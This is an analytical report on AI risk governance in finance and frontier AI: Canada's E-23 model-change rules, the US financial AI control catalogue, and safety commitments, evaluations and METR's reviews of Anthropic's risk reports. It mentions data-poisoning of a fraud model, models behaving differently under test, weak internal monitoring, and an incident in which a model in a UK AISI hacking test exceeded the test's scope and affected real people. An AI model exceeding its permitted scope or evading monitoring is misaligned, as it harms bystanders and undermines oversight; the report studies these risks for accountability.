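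The 2023 draft was more detailed on model changes than the final guideline. Under the draft, firms were to keep a catalogue of changes to a model's calibration, set thresholds for a material modification, and re-evaluate the model whenever it crossed one. After firms asked for more guidance on self-learning models, OSFI added some, including a mention of models that change their own parameters. It kept the expectation that firms define criteria for material changes but dropped the catalogue.

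A month after the last approval, the bank compares the approved version of its model with the current one. It runs both on the same million payments, which neither version has learned from and which include 2,000 frauds. The figures are invented:

| | Approved version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked, out of 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) | 1,660 (83%) |
| Genuine payments blocked, out of 998,000 | 3,000 (0.30%) | 3,300 (0.33%) |
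| Genuine payments blocked on accounts less than a year old, out of 50,000 | 200 (0.4%) | 600 (1.2%) |

The two versions make different decisions on 1,500 payments. Whether this is a material change depends on the rule the bank has chosen:

- **A fall in detection of more than two percentage points.** Detection has risen, so the change isn't material.
- **Different decisions on more than 0.5% of payments.** The figure is 0.15%, so again the change isn't material.
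- **Different decisions on a number of payments equal to more than 10% of those the approved version blocked.** That version blocked 4,600 payments, so the same 1,500 decisions come to about 33%, and the change is material.
- **A doubling of wrongful blocks for any group of customers.** The rate for new accounts has tripled, so the change is material.

Perhaps a criminal gang had been opening new accounts, and the model learned to treat every new account as suspicious. Many of the customers it now blocks could be young people or recent immigrants.

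As with the weekly updates in the British example, the bank should compare the current model with the approved version, not the previous night's. The first forum's report gives another reason to do so. In a "poisoning" attack, someone feeds a model contaminated data to make it learn the wrong lesson. A patient fraudster could make hundreds of harmless-looking payments to train the model to treat a certain pattern as safe, without changing it much on any one night.

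The guideline doesn't specify who inside the bank should write the rule that triggers a review. The model's owner coordinates monitoring, the reviewer can assess the results, and the approver decides whether the bank may keep using the model. If the fraud team writes the rule, it will probably prefer one that rarely triggers a review, partly for a good reason: freezing the model during a review could let new frauds through. It might be better for reviewers to propose limits in advance and for the approver to sign them, so that the model could change freely within those limits.

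The bank also has to decide which version to run while reviewers investigate a breach. Going back to the approved version would prevent 400 wrongful blocks on new accounts for every million payments but let through 60 more frauds. OSFI expects firms to have contingency plans for a model whose performance deteriorates, but this model is improving by one measure and getting worse by another.

If a supplier runs the model, the bank may not be able to see the parameters and may learn about an update only afterwards. It can still compare the old and new versions' decisions if the supplier lets it test both. Instead of a grace period, OSFI offers an exception for limited and specific uses, which is little help with a model that screens every card payment.

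### Working without a common toolkit

Canadian financial firms appear to have no common assessment tool. The appendix to E-23 lists what to record about each model, and neither forum produced a questionnaire, a metric or software. In December 2023 OSFI and FCAC sent firms a voluntary questionnaire on AI and quantum computing, according to the *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report*. It was meant to show the regulators how prepared firms were, not to help firms test particular systems.

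Each firm therefore has to build its own checks, with help from advisers if it can afford them. Published introductions to the guideline include *Strengthening decision-making with OSFI’s E-23 Model Risk Management Guideline*, from the consultancy Protiviti, and *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*, a law firm advisory by Austin and Ariganello (2026).

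OSFI's most practical text on AI, the July bulletin *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has less force than the guideline. It lists measures that institutions "can consider", such as giving AI agents short-lived credentials, restricting them to an approved list of tools, and requiring approval for high-impact actions. An engineer could test the tool restriction in an afternoon by instructing an agent to use a tool that isn't on the list. The bulletin also links to foreign material that firms can borrow from, including risk frameworks from the American standards agency NIST and a paper from MAS.

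Suppliers have been quick to treat the bulletin as firmer than guidance. In a blog post called *OSFI's Agentic AI Bulletin Is a Checklist Disguised as Guidance* (2026), the lending-software company Fundmore.ai concedes that the bulletin created no new legal duty but compares it to a polite supervisory letter. Like Alation with its MindForge guide, the company has a commercial interest in making compliance sound urgent.

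In October 2026, OSFI's head, Peter Routledge, said it was considering an AI "safety code" that would set minimum standards for financial institutions. He had earlier argued that regulators who tried to write rules for AI would probably be "acting too early" and risked doing more harm than good, Urosevic reported in *OSFI not thinking of touching AI regulation for now*. Frontier models and autonomous agents prompted the change of mind, according to Chouiekh's *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (2026). In a risk update published the day after Routledge spoke, OSFI called for stronger governance, controls and testing as AI advances, according to The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026).

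The code would probably build on the forum's work, but there is no draft yet. A minimum standard needs a level below which a firm fails, and neither EDGE nor AGILE has one. OSFI would have to work out those levels, and Routledge says its staff needs more AI specialists. Consultation could begin as early as spring 2027, around the time E-23 takes effect, so banks may be commenting on OSFI's minimums just after they finish writing their own.

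## The United States: a control catalogue for financial firms

American financial firms have written a shared list of 230 entries on how to control AI, something Canadian firms still lack. But in 2026 their supervisors, the federal banking agencies, narrowed their guidance on models and left generative AI out of it.

### Effective challenge before and after 2026

The central idea of SR 11-7, the 2011 American guidance on model risk, was that validators should provide "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve says this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with loan volumes, for example, has the wrong incentives.

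Models that validators stopped or changed are better evidence of this than an organisation chart, which reveals little. If a bank's validators raised 60 objections in a year and developers acted on two, either the objections were mostly trivial or the challenge wasn't effective.

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. They kept effective challenge but now put less weight on structure, saying that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. British supervisors still look for separate reporting lines. The US agencies also let a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete, if it limits or closely monitors that use.

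The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set no minimum size in 2011, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later chose a threshold of $1 billion. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. As in Canada's guideline, wrongly rejecting a borrower matters mostly because of what it costs the bank.

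A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance and leaves each bank to determine the right controls through its own risk management and governance practices. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers conclude that these tools are still subject to the general expectations that apply to any bank. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns themselves. The guidance therefore gives a bank several pages on validating a machine-learning credit score, but only a footnote on a chatbot that explains loan terms. The OCC said that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

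### Who wrote the catalogue

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework came out on 19 February 2026, two months before the revised guidance, and covers generative AI. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* attributes it to a partnership between a committee of financial regulators and an industry council. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports that the committee has 18 federal and state members and the council has more than 70, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard. It also reports that both groups credited the Cyber Risk Institute as a co-author.

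The institute is a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations. KPMG, a consultancy that contributed to the framework, treats it as the institute's own work. Its *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) reports that more than 100 financial entities took part, from credit unions to multinational banks. Neither Treasury nor KPMG names a consumer group among the participants.

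Authorship has practical consequences. Another consultancy, FTI Consulting, calls the document "the U.S. Treasury's" and compares it to a new sheriff in town. A compliance officer who reads that will probably defer to the framework more than to a list from a trade body.

The control catalogue builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 for voluntary use in any industry. NIST's framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories that describe outcomes, such as an organisation understanding the laws that apply to its AI. A bank can agree with every outcome and still not know what steps to take to achieve it.

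The Cyber Risk Institute's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to an international consultation, describes the new framework as adding a "practical fourth tier" below NIST's three. This tier consists of control objectives, short statements of what a safeguard must achieve, and a firm can file evidence against each one. There are 81 objectives under NIST's govern function, 47 under map, 59 under measure and 43 under manage. Each objective also has a label for one of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, so a bank can, for example, pull out all the objectives on fairness.

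### How the adoption stage sets the workload

A firm first completes a questionnaire about its use of AI. The answers put the whole firm in one of four stages, and each stage includes the objectives of the stages below it:

| Stage | Typical use of AI | Control objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | None in critical functions | 21 |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks, with no sensitive data and nothing customer-facing | 126 |
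| Evolving | Influences some outcomes but not critical decisions; no in-house models | 193 |
| Embedded | Autonomous decisions in critical functions, using sensitive data or in-house models | 230 |

The descriptions are KPMG's, and the numbers for the middle stages come from FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* (2026). The questionnaire covers business impact, governance, deployment, third-party AI, the firm's goals and the sensitivity of its data. Staff start with the six statements for the Embedded stage, work down, and stop at the first stage where any statement fits.

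One risky use can therefore put the entire firm in a higher category. This is cautious but hard on small lenders. A lender with a single in-house model that refuses loans automatically would probably count as Embedded and face all 230 objectives, as many as a multinational bank. In Singapore or Canada, the same lender would give that model a high rating and could apply lighter controls to its other tools. In the United States, it can presumably still put less effort into each objective, but it has to consider every one.

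FTI gives the example of a mid-sized bank that uses a chatbot to direct customers to help-desk resources and provides ChatGPT to all employees. FTI thinks the bank could plausibly call itself Minimal or Evolving, a difference of 67 objectives. KPMG's summary of the Minimal stage seems to rule out a customer-facing chatbot, so the two consultancies don't quite agree. FTI recommends choosing the higher stage, because a single employee who pastes customer data into ChatGPT could expose the bank to more risk than it has planned for. That is good advice, but the bank grades itself and has much less work to do if it chooses the lower stage.

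The order of the steps is also a problem, because the bank can't answer the questionnaire without knowing where it uses AI, but building an inventory of AI systems is one of the tasks in the catalogue. FTI's solution is to put together a rough inventory first.

### One outcome and its evidence

KPMG shows how the framework gets from a NIST function to a control objective:

| Level | Source | Content, in brief |
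|---|---|---|
| Function: Govern | NIST | The organisation has a culture of risk management |
| Category GV-1 | NIST | Its policies and practices on AI risk are in place, transparent and effective |
| Subcategory GV-1.1 | NIST | It understands, manages and documents the legal requirements for its AI |
| Control objective GV-1.1.1 | Cyber Risk Institute | It builds laws, contracts and other obligations into its policies and operations, and verifies compliance as they change |

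A companion guide then offers five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective.

For example, a bank might use a model to refuse personal loans. American law entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Under GV-1.1.1, the bank might file a register that links this law to its lending policy, the minutes of the meeting that approved the policy, and a template for rejection letters. A reviewer could check all of these without looking at the model. These documents would show that the bank knows about the law and has assigned someone to follow it, but the letters could still give the wrong reasons.

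The last part of the objective, on verifying compliance, could lead the bank to test the model's behaviour. Staff might compare the stated reason in each of 200 rejection letters with the inputs that most lowered the applicant's score. If the two matched in 176 cases, the bank would learn that about one letter in eight was misleading. But GV-1.1.1 does not set an acceptable error rate or require this test. Another bank could have a lawyer review the template and file the lawyer's memo under the same objective.

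Objectives under the measure function should come closer to behaviour, and some do. MS-2.4.1 covers monitoring a system's performance in production. If two banks had similar chatbots, one giving wrong answers 1% of the time and the other 9%, each could file a monthly report that was good evidence the bank was monitoring its chatbot. The control doesn't distinguish between the chatbots, although a reader of the reports could.

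Other objectives under Measure don't involve measuring a model. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarises Measure 2.10.3 as having procedures for tracking people's consent to the use of their data. According to NIST's *Measure*, part of its online playbook, a firm should document the risks that it "will not – or cannot" measure. Recording such a gap is better than hiding it, but doesn't show how large the risk is.

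The shutdown controls are easier to test. American Banker reports that the framework calls for a way to disengage a system quickly if its performance becomes inconsistent. A bank can run a drill, time the shutdown and check whether customers can still get help from a person. The drill would not show whether staff would notice in time that a system needed to be shut down.

So most of this evidence is documentary, as with the Veritas checklists, and the firm decides how much behavioural testing to do in support of it. The Cyber Risk Institute defends combining documentation with testing. It argues that firms may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reached a decision, and that supervisors should concentrate on governance, testing, monitoring and documentation instead of full explainability. It also points out that generative systems can give different answers under identical conditions,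 so a single round of testing before launch isn't enough. Testing and monitoring deserve far more weight than governance and documentation.

### What a shared list is good for

A common list makes firms' answers easier to compare. If forty banks file their monitoring reports under MS-2.4.1, an auditor can compare them to see which bank tests most thoroughly. KPMG says the framework is meant for suppliers as well as financial firms, so it could also give suppliers a single list of questions, which they have reason to want.

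A firm could also use the same file with several examiners. An American banking group may answer to the OCC for its national bank, the Federal Reserve for its parent company and state agencies for other businesses. The Cyber Risk Institute already had a widely applicable list of cybersecurity controls, and it linked the AI framework to that list so that firms could extend their existing assessments.

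Small firms may gain the most. The revised model guidance is mainly for large banks, and a community bank is unlikely to have staff who can turn NIST's outcomes into controls. The framework is free, and in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, an official singled out small and mid-sized institutions as the ones it should help. A bank that has barely started with AI has only 21 objectives to consider, but its first few modest uses raise the number to 126, which is when the framework becomes difficult for a small firm.

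### Too many controls and no pass marks

The companion guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, for a total of about 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence. KPMG stresses that these are illustrations, so no firm has to adopt them all. But FTI expects a bank at the Evolving stage to check or introduce 193 controls, involving its board and its legal, compliance, technology, vendor management and human resources staff.

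With that much to do, staff will be tempted to write the shortest acceptable answer. Totals can also mislead. A bank that meets 184 of its 193 objectives can report 95% completion to its board, even if the nine it misses include monitoring the model it uses to refuse loans.

The lack of thresholds is the more serious weakness. None of the objectives that KPMG and FTI describe has a pass mark, and it would be hard to write one that suited both a fraud model and a chatbot. The catalogue could have set minimums for a few common uses, such as how many rejection letters a lender should sample. Singapore's spreadsheet of guardrails is organised around particular uses, though it doesn't specify how well each control must work.

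A detailed list also needs updating. The framework's references include SR 11-7, which the agencies withdrew eight weeks after Treasury released the catalogue, and NIST is revising its own framework, on which the catalogue is based.

### What supervisors have said about its standing

Treasury presented the framework as "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements". In *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen calls it non-binding "soft law" but expects it to become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that state regulators will use Treasury's framework to understand emerging best practice, even if federal oversight is less aggressive.

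Examiners have since started to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (June 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers in September that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

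The OCC (2026) followed in November with a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance had left out. The OCC calls these technologies "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order uses for what the law had called artificial intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, third-party risk and independent challenge.

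The OCC suggests that a bank may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, the authority it gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. This approach sensibly corrects the April guidance, whose definition of a model excludes most rules-based software. In the industry catalogue, by contrast, the stage of the whole firm determines which controls apply.

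Banks now have an industry catalogue, a state playbook and a federal framework, so a single file is less likely to satisfy every examiner. The same inventory or monitoring report could support all three, but the bank has to work out where it belongs in each.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably read it anyway, since it covers the subjects an examiner may raise.

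Examiners may have little leverage if they dislike the answers. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. While those policies remain, auditors and business partners may put more pressure on a bank to follow the catalogue than its federal supervisor does.

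## Frontier AI: from safety commitments to model evaluations

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They agreed to assess the risks of their most capable models before releasing them, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

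The commitments left each company to choose the risks, the thresholds and the tests. Companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to publish safety frameworks explaining their choices before the next summit, in February 2025. About a dozen had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

France published the Paris Call, a recent safety commitment, on 9 November 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). They committed to having ways to shut models down, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate".

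This wording is hardly firmer than Seoul's, and the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta, which both signed in Seoul, did not sign this time. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power. The signatories also declared, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is true, but it makes it harder to say who is responsible when nobody runs a test. After the talks, President Macron named independent public assessments as one of three priorities, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

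Six American companies had made a more specific promise in September by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The arrangement resembles model risk management at a bank. The accord establishes who should carry out checks, but an external auditor would still have to ask the company what level of risk it considers acceptable. The accord creates no legal duties, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation.

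### One promise inside a safety framework

All three texts call for testing in some form. A company's safety framework breaks the promise to test for severe risks before release into steps, and each step involves a choice:

| Step | Example | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Biological weapons | Which harms are severe enough to include |
| Capability threshold | The model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training | How much help is significant |
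| Evaluation | Compare people's work with and without the model | Who takes part, and which result is worrying |
| Safeguard | Filters that block dangerous requests | How many requests may get through |
| Decision | Release the model, strengthen the safeguards or hold it back | Who decides, and who can overrule them |

Anthropic went through these steps before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial, two groups wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of the model without its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's system card, the plans scored an average of 25% without the model and 63% with it, about two and a half times as high. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could have been quite different.

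The trial doesn't settle whether this counts as significant help. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so the result may exaggerate the danger, but a real attacker could spend months with the model. Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with filters for dangerous conversations and tighter security against theft.

These frameworks use tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. If a model fails an easy test of a dangerous skill, the company can be fairly confident that the model can't do harder tasks of the same kind. But a model that passes may be only slightly better than the test requires, or far better. Once models pass nearly every task, the test is "saturated" and can no longer rule anything out, so the company needs a harder test or has to rely on judgement.

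This has happened with Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before. The summary also describes a failure at the safeguard step, where a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed.

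Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for such changes, since people who wrote a threshold two years earlier had to guess which tests would be useful. But when the company that wants to release a model also writes the threshold, outsiders have trouble telling whether a change corrects the threshold or just makes the model easier to release.

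Anthropic has become less strict about the final step, the decision. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised the third version of the company's framework for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the criticism and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. But in Seoul, companies promised not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, whatever their rivals did.

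### Who writes the shared methods

Two companies can both promise to test for hacking ability and get very different results from the same model. If the model solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will report 10%. One who allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. Better tools or instructions can raise the score further. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and their scores are hard to compare without a shared method for it.

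Three kinds of body have worked on shared methods:

| Body | Who drafts | Who can object | What binds a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The forum and experts from its member companies | Mainly the members | Nothing |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed | Companies, academics and civil society groups could comment on drafts | The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding |
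| Public AI security institutes | Government researchers | Developers, which control much of the access | Usually an agreement with the developer |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The Forum is the closest thing in frontier AI to a consortium like Veritas. In 2025 it published technical reports on assessing capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. These reports explain the options to a company writing its first framework and give companies a common vocabulary, but they don't set a common threshold.

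The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, decides which are acceptable, and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests. The company proceeds only if the risk is acceptable, and it sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office.

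The company still sets its own tiers, but it has to explain them to a regulator that can disagree. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. About a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the code. Some campaign groups complained that separate workshops gave model developers too much influence. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

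Public institutes do much of their work by testing models. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. AISI publishes Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations, so other people can repeat a test instead of relying on a written description.

A test can itself cause harm. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately allowed internet access, as was their standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses for general release. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting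 incident* (2026).

AISI published its own account of the incident on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default. Anthropic followed with an investigation in October. Repeating a test also matters, because at a rate of nine in 43, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to review the argument.

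Anthropic's case consists of eight claims. In brief, it argues that:

- its models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly;
- the misbehaviour it knows about would do little damage;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely;
- misalignment that appears only in certain situations has a low expected harm;
- safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases.

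The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that nobody is likely to have engineered misalignment. The company considers its safeguards "likely" to stop catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to stop it if a model is misaligned everywhere and nobody knows. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is very weak independent validation because Claude is from the same family as the models under assessment.

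METR published its findings on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made only small changes after receiving the company's comments and did not change its conclusions.

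METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But METR based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reason for a low rating matters because capabilities change quickly. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 4,000. If the next model has a 20% chance of being capable enough, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 200. A company whose low rating depended on good safeguards could reuse more of its argument for the next model than one whose rating depended on limited capabilities.

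METR also had a specific reason for discounting the safeguards. Anthropic monitors how its staff use its models internally, partly to catch a model that is doing something harmful. After seeing examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

More seriously, METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating should then reduce the reader's estimate only to about 16%. If the methods gave a "low" rating just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate should fall to about 3%. The published rating would be the same in both cases, so the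 reader needs to know how likely the methods are to detect a high risk.

METR (2026) had raised a related concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that models may behave differently under test. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought several parts of the argument were weak without more analysis. It was also more confident because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model, which is the decision the Seoul commitments were supposed to govern.

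Outside criticism can improve a company's argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic assessment of the risks from automated research. It found that the original didn't adequately support its conclusion, then reviewed changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. The October verdict suggests the arguments about misalignment still needed a lot of work. That verdict is only a best guess by three people who had read one company document. METR did not test the models for this review, so its agreement is much weaker evidence than a successful independent test would be.

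### More access and more redactions

Two other METR documents, both from 5 November, drew on far more information. Anthropic shared the private version of its risk report and extensive other data for an assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

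The two versions of Anthropic's report gave somewhat different impressions of how much research had sped up. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

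METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate worry, because details of how to speed up AI research could make the risk worse. METR partly made up for the redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have reached a different conclusion if they had seen it.

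Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Redactions were less of a problem here, since METR reported that, with a few noted exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Internal use is worth assessing because a model can do damage inside a company long before release, and tests run just before release would come too late.

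### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have turned parts of these voluntary promises into law:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Much the same as California |
| Timing | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
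| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on releasing a model, and report critical incidents | Similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

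In California and New York, the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither state requires an outside evaluation. A large developer in California must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, so it can comply by stating that it used none.

Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that ignores its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so a developer that promises little leaves less to enforce. The fines are also small relative to revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just meets the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

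The EU has the strongest tools. Developers must comply with the AI Act, and signing the voluntary code of practice is the most straightforward way to show that they do. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate. The Commission can also request information, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, restrict it in the European market. By December 2026 the Commission had held these enforcement powers for only four months, so nobody yet knows how willing it is to overrule a company's judgement of acceptable risk.

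New York's law places the office that oversees frontier AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that investigated the Apple Card.

### Who should do the assessing

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own and announced in October that it had started with METR. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

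Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything, because some information could help attackers or competitors. Independent evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions. They need expertise in testing frontier models, and they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and with Accenture, the consultancy that helped write most of the Veritas methods.

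The trade press soon raised questions about METR's independence, for example in Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Gyges (2026) had already argued, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replied that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

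The objection about authority seems stronger than the one about social ties. METR showed little sign of wanting to please Anthropic in its October review, even though the company could have vetoed it. But METR can only publish its criticism. It can't make Anthropic fix its monitoring or delay a model, and Anthropic could end the arrangement if it became too uncomfortable.

Amodei's next proposal would give that authority to the state. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause but would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to find problems before a flawed model could affect its successor, though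 60 days is short for a difficult investigation.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December. The term means that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Expensive assessments and waiting periods would be easier for Anthropic to bear than for a new rival. Applying the rules only to the largest developers, as California and New York do, could keep the cost down, but it wouldn't settle who writes the tests.

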